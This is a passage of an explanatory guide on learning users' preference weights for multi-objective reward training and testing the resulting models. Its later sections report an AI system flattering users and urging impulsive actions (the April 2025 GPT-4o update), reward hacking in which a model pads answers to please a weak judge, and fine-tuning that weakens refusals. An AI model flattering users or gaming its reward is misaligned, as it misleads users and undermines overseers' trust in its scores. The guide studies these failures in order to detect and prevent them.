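H = c·I + the sum of p(1 − p)·d·dᵀ over the questions so far,

where I is the identity matrix, c is a small constant, d is a question's contrast in base rewards and p is the predicted probability of the user's choice. A question with a predictable answer adds little, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The next question is the one with the largest √(dᵀH⁻¹d), which measures how far the prediction could still be off.

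Suppose there are two base rewards, c is 0.1, and the user has answered four questions in which the answers differed by 1 point on the first reward only. If the user was equally likely to pick either answer each time, the entries of H are 0.1 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.1 for the first reward and 0.1 for the second. Another question of the same kind would score 0.95, while one whose answers differ by 1 point on the second reward only would score 3.16, so PReF chooses the latter and generates a pair of answers that differ in this way. In simulations, 15 questions chosen like this worked better than 40 random ones.

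### PReF with simulated and real users

Shenfeld and colleagues first tested PReF on 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as wanting concise and formal answers. After 5 choices, PReF scored 77%, about the same as an earlier method called variational preference learning (78%). After 20 choices, PReF scored 85%, while the earlier method had stopped improving at 80%. Training a separate reward model for each user took about 25 times as many choices to reach the same performance.

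A second test used profiles of 1,500 people from PRISM, a dataset of opinions on language models. These people had written system prompts saying how they wanted a model to behave. Answers written with those prompts beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, while PReF's answers did so 76.7% of the time after 5 choices and 80.2% after 10. However, a language model judged the answers, playing each person from their profile.

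The study with real people had 28 volunteers according to the main text, though the appendix shows results for 25. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF estimated the coefficients from the first 15 choices, and the last 15 tested the result. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

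PReF couldn't change GPT-4o itself, so GPT-4o revised its default answer in many styles and PReF picked the revision with the highest predicted reward. The study didn't compare these picks with revisions chosen without the volunteer's choices, so some of the gain may come from revising the answer, or from styles nearly everyone likes. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base rewards, learned from simulated users with only seven kinds of trait, may not have covered what the indifferent group cared about.

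Better base rewards would need data in which many people judge the same pairs. Most datasets lack such data, and even PRISM had to be filled in with simulated choices.

LoRe, published by Bose, Xiong and colleagues in 2025, makes a similar assumption. Its name refers to low-rank reward modelling, which describes many users' rewards with a few shared components. According to *The Missing Coefficients*, both PReF and LoRe infer a user's weights on components learned across users and return a single best estimate. Both need data from other users before they can start.

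### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

A developer who already has specialists doesn't need to learn new base rewards. In September 2026, researchers at Monash University proposed Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM) in *The Missing Coefficients*. BPM infers a user's weights on existing rewards and uses them as the coefficients for merging the specialists. It works as follows:

1. Standardise every reward, so that one unit means one standard deviation.
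2. For each pair the user has judged, calculate the reward contrast and divide it by its largest entry in absolute value.
3. Start from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights before any choices, and update it as in the example above.
4. Average the weights over the updated distribution, called the posterior, and merge the specialists in those shares.

The prior for the weights is a Dirichlet distribution with the same parameter for every objective. Before a user makes any choices, the average weights are therefore equal, and BPM returns an equal merge. The researchers set the parameter separately for each task, using reward scores but no users' choices. The values were 0.20, 0.25 and 0.99. The lower values give more prior probability to users who care mainly about a few objectives.

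The temperature has its own prior, and BPM infers it together with the weights. This is necessary because the division in step 2 keeps the weighted contrast between −1 and 1. With a fixed temperature of 1, the model could never give a choice a probability above 73%, however consistent the user was. The division also discards the size of the difference, so two nearly identical answers can produce the same contrast as B and C, although the user's choice between them is much weaker evidence of their weights.

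With many objectives, a few choices leave most of the weights undetermined. The researchers prove that n choices give direct information about at most n independent directions among the weights. The weights of 29 specialists sum to one, so they have 28 such directions, and after 10 choices at least 18 of these depend on the prior.

They also prove that the average weights approach the user's true weights as choices accumulate, if the user follows the Bradley-Terry model and the pairs are varied enough. The merged model is the best one available only if the user's preference weights are also the best merge coefficients, and often they aren't.

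### How well the inferred weights worked

The researchers tested BPM on three tasks with small models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They trained 29 specialist models for summarising radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for stories, each on one reward. Language models simulated six users for summaries, six for captions and seven for stories. An emergency doctor, for example, wanted the urgent finding first and as briefly as possible, while a children's librarian wanted familiar words and a reassuring ending. The same simulated users then judged the results on new inputs.

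The table shows how often they preferred BPM's output to another method's. The percentages leave out ties and cases where the verdict changed when the two outputs swapped places. A percentage below 50% means the other method did better.

| BPM compared with | Summaries, 100 choices | Summaries, 500 | Captions, 100 | Captions, 500 | Stories, 100 | Stories, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merging | 91.7% | 88.4% | 77.1% | 78.7% | 64.3% | 76.1% |
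| Single estimate in the style of PReF and LoRe | 74.9% | 84.1% | 72.1% | 75.3% | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| Weights from a written description | 59.6% | 81.9% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 58.9% | 72.4% |
| Principles inferred from choices, in the prompt | 74.4% | 88.6% | 48.2% | 59.5% | 44.0% | 52.6% |
| Maximum-likelihood weights | 28.4% | 43.9% | 44.7% | 45.4% | 43.4% | 46.3% |
| DPO for each user | 37.9% | 57.6% | 7.9% | 16.0% | 36.1% | 49.0% |

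BPM clearly beat equal merging and was already ahead after 10 choices on all three tasks. The early lead matters because few users would make 100 choices, which would take 50 minutes at half a minute each.

Weights derived from a written description did worse than BPM in every case. To set them, a language model read the description that defined the simulated user, which BPM did not use, and divided 100 points among the rewards. This is some evidence for asking users to choose between answers instead of describing what they want, at least when the description has to be converted into weights. Text was more competitive with BPM when it was put in the prompt. A language model turned 100 choices into written principles, and the model merged with equal weights did slightly better than BPM for captions and stories when given those principles as a system prompt.

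Maximum-likelihood estimation uses the same choices and Bradley-Terry model as BPM but no priors, and its weights beat BPM's throughout. BPM's prior pulls the weights towards equality, which makes its merged models less distinctive. An adapted version of Spectral Souping's estimator, which also allows negative weights, did better still on captions and stories.

In return, BPM's weights depend less on which choices the user happened to make. The researchers fitted each user's weights to three different sets of 100 choices and added up the absolute differences between the resulting weights. For summaries, the average total was 0.47 with BPM and 0.81 with maximum likelihood, out of a possible 2. For captions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.98. This stability is a weak reason to accept less preferred answers, because users see only the answers.

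DPO, which trained a new adapter on each user's choices, beat BPM in all three tasks after 100 choices. After 500, BPM was ahead on summaries and about level with DPO on stories. BPM's advantage is that it needs no training run for each user, but it saves no storage, since its merged adapter is as large as the one DPO trains.

BPM gets an adapter of that size by averaging the LoRA factors B and A separately, the shortcut that can cancel what the specialists learned. The shortcut did only modest harm here: with 500 choices, versions of BPM that averaged the changes correctly won 57.5% of comparisons against the standard version for captions, 53.0% for stories and 49.8% for summaries.

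The weights can also be useful without merging. The researchers used GRPO to train two summary models on weighted sums, one with the weights inferred for the emergency doctor and one with those inferred for a ward doctor. The simulated emergency doctor preferred the model trained with their own weights to one trained with equal weights in 85% of comparisons, and the simulated ward doctor did so in 98%. Neither model was clearly better than the corresponding BPM merge.

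Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated users. In the only human test, one author chose between captions, first as a picture-book editor and then as a magazine editor. The picture-book model won 89 of 94 decided comparisons in the first role, and the magazine model won 93 of 96 in the second. The author didn't know which model had written which caption, but did know what the test was meant to show, and the two roles called for nearly opposite preferences.

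### Inconsistent choices

Real users contradict themselves. If the user in the first example chooses B over C and then C over B, the mean weight returns to 0.50, but the probability that the weight is 0.5 rises from 33% to 41%, because a user with balanced weights is the most likely to make both choices. At a higher temperature, each choice changes the estimate less. At τ = 2, the first choice of B would move the mean only to 0.53.

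The BPM experiments provide little evidence about inconsistent users, because the researchers kept only choices on which the simulated user gave the same verdict with the answers in either order. In a separate simulation, they reversed 5% or 15% of the choices at random, and BPM's 90% intervals for the weights still contained the true values 87% to 91% of the time. But in other simulations with 10 and 25 choices, intervals computed from the prior alone also had about the right coverage, and were no wider. The intervals can show a developer that a user's weights are still uncertain, but they depend heavily on the prior. When the researchers doubled the Dirichlet parameter used for fitting, coverage fell to between 71% and 77%.

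### Preferences that no objective captures

A more serious problem arises when a user cares about something that none of the rewards measures. Suppose a user always picks the answer that cites its sources, but the only rewards are for helpfulness and brevity. The answer with citations is the long, helpful one in 8 of 10 pairs and the short one in the other two. With the three possible weights and τ = 0.5, the mean weight on helpfulness rises to 0.76, and the weight of 0.8 gets a probability of 87%. Despite this fairly high probability, the system gives the user long answers without citations.

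More choices of the same kind would only increase this confidence. *The Missing Coefficients* proves that when the choice model is wrong, the estimate converges to the weights that best fit the pairs the user saw. Testing the weights on more pairs from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because the weights would still predict about 8 in 10 choices correctly. To detect it, the developer has to show the user new answers from the reweighted model next to the old model's answers, and could also ask the user to explain a few choices.

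If the weights predict a user's new choices badly, repeating some questions helps to find the cause. An objective is probably missing if the user gives the same answers, but if the answers change, the user may have no strong preference.

Existing rewards can sometimes substitute for a missing one. One simulated user judged radiology summaries by whether they kept the report's degree of certainty, for example by not turning a possible fracture into a definite one. None of the 29 rewards targets this directly, but many compare the summary with the one in the original report, which should get the certainty right. After 100 choices, BPM beat equal merging for this user in 92% of comparisons with one set of specialists and 70% with the other. These were the lowest figures among the six users, but still clear improvements.

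### Weights that change with the prompt

Some choices look contradictory only because the user's preferences change from task to task. Liu and colleagues train a small network, the Preference Orchestrator, to predict weights from the prompt alone. The network can also supply default weights for users who haven't set any.

To create training targets, they take existing preference data and score the preferred answer to each prompt with every reward model. If r_k is the score on objective k, the target weight is

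exp(r_k/τ) / (exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_K/τ)),

where τ now controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. If people preferred B, with 2 points for helpfulness and 0 for brevity, the targets at τ = 1 are 0.88 and 0.12.

Liu and colleagues argue that a preferred answer reflects the right balance for its prompt. But a high score on an objective doesn't show that it affected the choice. Almost any answer to a question about autumn leaves is harmless, so harmlessness could get a large weight where it makes no difference. The calculation also ignores the rejected answer, which would show what people gave up. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, so the target weights are partly arbitrary. For example, adding 2 points to every brevity reward would change the target weights for B to 0.5 and 0.5.

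The reported results are still good. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on four objectives from UltraFeedback. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, the version with predicted weights won 63.5% of comparisons against an older GPT-4 model, while the version with equal weights won 44.2%. Ordinary PPO with a single reward won 55.3%, so the equal-weight version was a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues also present a theorem as proof that predicted weights come close to the ideal policy given enough data. However, the theorem only shows that a lower limit on the remaining gap shrinks to zero, which doesn't establish that the gap itself shrinks.

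*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the network and the language model together, whereas the Preference Orchestrator's network is fixed before the language model is trained. (The method is unrelated to the similarly named corrector model from 2024.) At each step, the network predicts weights for a prompt, the language model writes answers using those weights, and the reward models score them. The language model then trains on the highest-scoring answers. The network is updated both to make those answers more probable and to bring its predicted weights closer to targets calculated from the scores with the formula above.

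This lets the weights adjust as the model progresses, but it is somewhat circular because the targets depend on the model's current answers. If the model refuses too often, its answers score high on harmlessness and low on helpfulness, so the network learns to weight harmlessness more.

The weights can also affect the language model in only a limited way. A small network turns them into a vector, which the model adds to its internal state just before the output layer. The vector is the same at every point in the answer, so the weights can only raise or lower each token's score by a fixed amount. That could make words like "sorry" more or less common, but it can't make the model brief in one paragraph and thorough in the next. Xu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on summaries and assistant dialogue, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

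Neither network learns anything about the individual user, so two people who type the same question get the same predicted weights. A developer could centre the prior on those weights in a method like BPM, then update them from each user's choices.

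## Testing the changed model and recognising failures

Checks before training can show whether a reward is fit to use, but not what a model will learn from it, so the finished model needs its own tests. It makes sense to run the quick automatic tests first and ask people to read its answers last.

### Scoring every objective at several weights

The developer sets aside prompts not used in training and has the changed model answer them at several weight settings. With two objectives, weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on one of them cover the range. With more objectives, a practical selection is each extreme, equal weights, the default and a few settings that users often choose. The developer then scores every answer on every objective, including any with a weight of zero, because training does nothing to protect those. At least one judge should be independent of training, because the training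 rewards tend to overrate the model.

The number of prompts limits how small a difference the test can detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, an average over 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 0.2, and an average over 1,000 has one of about 0.06. Using the same prompts at every setting makes comparisons more precise, because a hard prompt then lowers all the averages.

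### Checking that a higher weight raises its objective

A rank correlation for each objective is a simple check, which de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, recommend. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6·(sum of squared rank differences) / (n·(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of settings. Suppose weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on brevity give average brevity scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1. The scores rank 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, so the squared differences from the weights' ranks add up to 2, and ρ is 0.9. A model that ignored its weights would average about 0.

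The correlation uses only the order of the scores, so scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54 would give a correlation of 1 even though no user would notice the change. The developer should also look at the range of the scores.

A negative correlation between an objective's weight and its average reward doesn't always mean that training failed. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a good or a bad answer. The good answer earns 1 point for helpfulness and 3 for clarity, and the bad one earns nothing. With β = 1 and weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on clarity, the best policy gives the good answer 93% of the time. Swapping the weights lowers this to 80%, because the larger clarity reward now counts for less against the KL penalty. Average helpfulness therefore falls when its weight rises. For an ideal policy with two objectives, raising the weight on helpfulness is only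 guaranteed not to reduce average helpfulness minus average clarity. Putting the rewards on comparable scales fixes the problem in this example.

### What hypervolume misses

Hypervolume, the size of the region under the front, does not depend on which weights produced which result. In the earlier example, three policies with average rewards of (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) had a hypervolume of 6. The hypervolume would still be 6 if the model gave brief answers to users who asked for thorough ones and thorough answers to users who asked for brief ones.

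De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested this on game-playing agents. One agent took preference weights as input, and another, trained with ordinary PPO, ignored them. They ran each agent in 30 batches of episodes, giving the first agent a different set of weights for each batch.

| Game | Hypervolume, agent that takes weights | Hypervolume, agent that ignores them | Rank correlations for the agent that takes weights |
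|---|---|---|---|
| Battle arena | 0.37 | 1.33 | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.02 | 1.17 | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |

The agent that ignored the weights had the larger hypervolume in two of the three games, mainly because it earned higher rewards. That is an advantage, but a user could not control the agent by changing the weights. The separate correlations also reveal problems that an average would hide. In Snake, an agent responded well to one weight but moved in the wrong direction for another. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that the reward design caused the wrong response.

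### Comparing with the old model and with a prompt

The changed model should beat the old one on the new objective without losing much on the others. It should also beat the old model when the old model's prompt includes a sentence asking for the new quality, which is often harder.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods for making two small Gemma 2 models express a given concept in their answers, using 500 concepts. For the main prompting baseline, a language model turned each concept into a short instruction. GPT-4o-mini graded from 0 to 2 how clearly each answer expressed the concept and how directly it addressed the user's request. The table shows changes from the unmodified 2-billion-parameter model. DiffMean is the simple form of activation steering described earlier, and A-PSR is a trained version that varies its strength from token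 to token.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 1.12 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.34 | 0.58 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

The adapter expressed the concept slightly better than the prompt did, but lost almost three times as much relevance in English. Many of the concepts probably had little to do with the questions, so some loss of relevance was likely. Still, a developer who looked only at the first column would have chosen A-PSR. On either model, no activation steering method had a stronger effect than the prompt without also having larger side effects, averaged over eleven measures.

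The concept gains mostly carried over to the other languages (Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish), but 11 of the 13 methods in the full comparison lost more relevance there than in English. A developer should therefore test in every language that many users write in.

### Testing what no reward measures

Training can change qualities that none of the rewards cover. A good starting point for testing these is Yang and colleagues' list, which includes fluency, knowledge, mathematics, following instructions, social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Yang and colleagues ran the less resource-intensive tests on all 500 concepts and the others on 50. Similarly, a developer could run the less resource-intensive tests at every weight setting and the others at the default and the extremes.

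Scores from different tests should be kept separate because an average can hide a large drop in one of them. If nine scores don't change and the safety score falls by 0.5, the average of all ten falls by only 0.05. Comparing the length of the old and new answers and counting which words have become more common can also reveal changes in behaviour that nobody thought to test for, and it takes almost no computation.

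### Having people read the answers

Readers should compare answers from the original and changed models without knowing which is which, and judge them as a whole before seeing any scoring rubric. A rubric can reverse the verdict, as it did for the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong judge. Frontier models given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. Conciseness fell most, by 2.91 points on a 7-point scale.

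A random sample of answers shows what users will usually get. Developers should also read the answers with the highest training rewards, where reward hacking is most likely, and those that differ most from the old model's. They should include some long conversations, because a habit that seems charming once can become irritating by the tenth reply.

Reading random answers is a poor way to find rare failures. If 100 random answers contain no dangerous one, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Testers need prompts written to provoke these failures.

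### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and doubts, and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including how correct, helpful and safe the answers are and whether users like them. It tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. This update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

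User ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changes that are harmless separately can together make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main reward scores the flattering answer 1 point lower, while each of three new signals scores it 2 points higher. Each new signal added has a weight of 0.15, and the main reward has the remaining weight. With one new signal, the flattering answer is behind by 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 points. With all three, the main reward's weight falls to 0.55, and the flattering answer leads by 0.45 × 2 − 0.55 × 1 = 0.35 points.

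OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI also ran a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Such trials use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one relied partly on the same kind of signal as the new reward. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too.

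Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They weren't explicitly testing for flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose its positive results over these impressions and released the update, which it later described as the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to quickly reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

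A sign of sycophancy is that the changed model agrees with users more often than the old one does, particularly when they are wrong. A developer can test for this by asking factual questions with and without a mistaken opinion from the user, and counting how often the opinion changes the answer. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good, and to let volunteers try some models before release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

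These measures mostly help catch the problem. To prevent it, a developer can test the combined model as thoroughly as its parts and keep the main reward's weight fixed when adding signals. The developer can also count the thumbs reward only when an answer passes a threshold on the main reward.

### The "Nerdy" reward and the goblins

OpenAI also planned to let users choose between several default personalities. One of these, Nerdy, led to the goblin problem mentioned earlier. The problem developed gradually, without a sudden fall in any test score. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began examining its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for them to be included in the examination. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't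 seem alarming at the time.

Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". When OpenAI broke the numbers down by personality, it found that two thirds of the mentions came from the Nerdy personality, which produced only a small share of answers. A trend picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly across personalities, so OpenAI suspected the training for Nerdy.

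OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to audit the rewards. Codex compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. If the tasks had differed, answers with the creature words might have scored higher only because those words were more common in high-scoring tasks. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out because it favoured the creature words in about three quarters of the datasets. That share doesn't show how large the advantage was, but even a small one can add up when training applies it repeatedly.

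The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can spread it further. The reward makes creature words more common in the model's answers, and developers then reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Training on these examples makes the model still more likely to use the words, even without the reward. OpenAI found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal habits, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

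OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less once Nerdy was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the model.

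Comparing word counts for each setting with those from the previous model would show this kind of failure early. A developer also has to compare answers given without the setting, since the habit may have spread to them. To repair the failure, the developer has to remove the faulty reward and the affected training data as well as the setting, or the next model may learn the habit again.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

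Over-optimisation is a more general problem. Early in training, the reward and the true quality of the answers usually rise together. Later, reward hacking can lower quality while the reward keeps rising. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, where the bias includes higher scores for long or flattering answers. Over-optimisation occurs when training increases the bias term and not the quality.

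*Rubric Dropout* trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in the run every answer reached the length limit.

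The sign of over-optimisation is that the two judges' scores move in opposite directions. A gap between the scores is weak evidence, because one judge may be more lenient, but a constant difference in leniency can't make one score fall while the other rises. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, so it graded only occasional checkpoints.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured during training without a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write as if it could see the rubric. When the model was trained with a weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where a panel of frontier models gave its highest scores. The training reward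 kept rising almost to the end, so it did not indicate when to stop.

The simplest remedy is to keep regular checkpoints and use the one that the independent judge scores highest. The rubric dropout described earlier, at a rate of about 50%, also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from the stronger judge over steps 400–600, by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The peak scores rose by only 0.3 and 2.3 points, so a developer who stops at the right time gets most of the benefit without dropout.

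Neither remedy adds a missing criterion. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% checked that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. Adding criteria that penalise errors and padding is a sensible response, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines with DPO when the model moves far from its reference. It also reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the reward's accuracy among the best answers matters most. New labels are therefore likely to be most useful on pairs of strong answers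 from the current model.

Quality does not always decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring ones does no harm. Only errors that favour worse answers are dangerous, so developers need to measure quality during training instead of stopping after a fixed number of steps.

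### When harmless training weakens safety

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data are harmless. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful examples did. The developer of a mathematics or brevity adapter could easily miss this, because the scores for the new objective would look fine.

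A rise in the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer is a sign that fine-tuning has weakened the model's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures this share with HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and a language model as judge. The share is close to zero for a model with working safety training, so even a modest rise should be visible. The developer should run the same test before and after fine-tuning, at every available weight setting. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

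One remedy is to add harmful requests paired with good refusals to the fine-tuning data, just as mixing in earlier prompts protects other skills. The method in *RefusalGuard* is instead designed to preserve the internal activation patterns that lead to refusals. Models fine-tuned on GSM8K with this method stayed much safer than those fine-tuned with standard LoRA, and their mathematics scores were competitive.

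It may be possible to reverse the damage after it has happened. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that directs harmful requests towards a refusal, and that this also explains why safety can be recovered. A short round of safety training might then be enough, but it would change the model again, so the developer would have to retest all the objectives.
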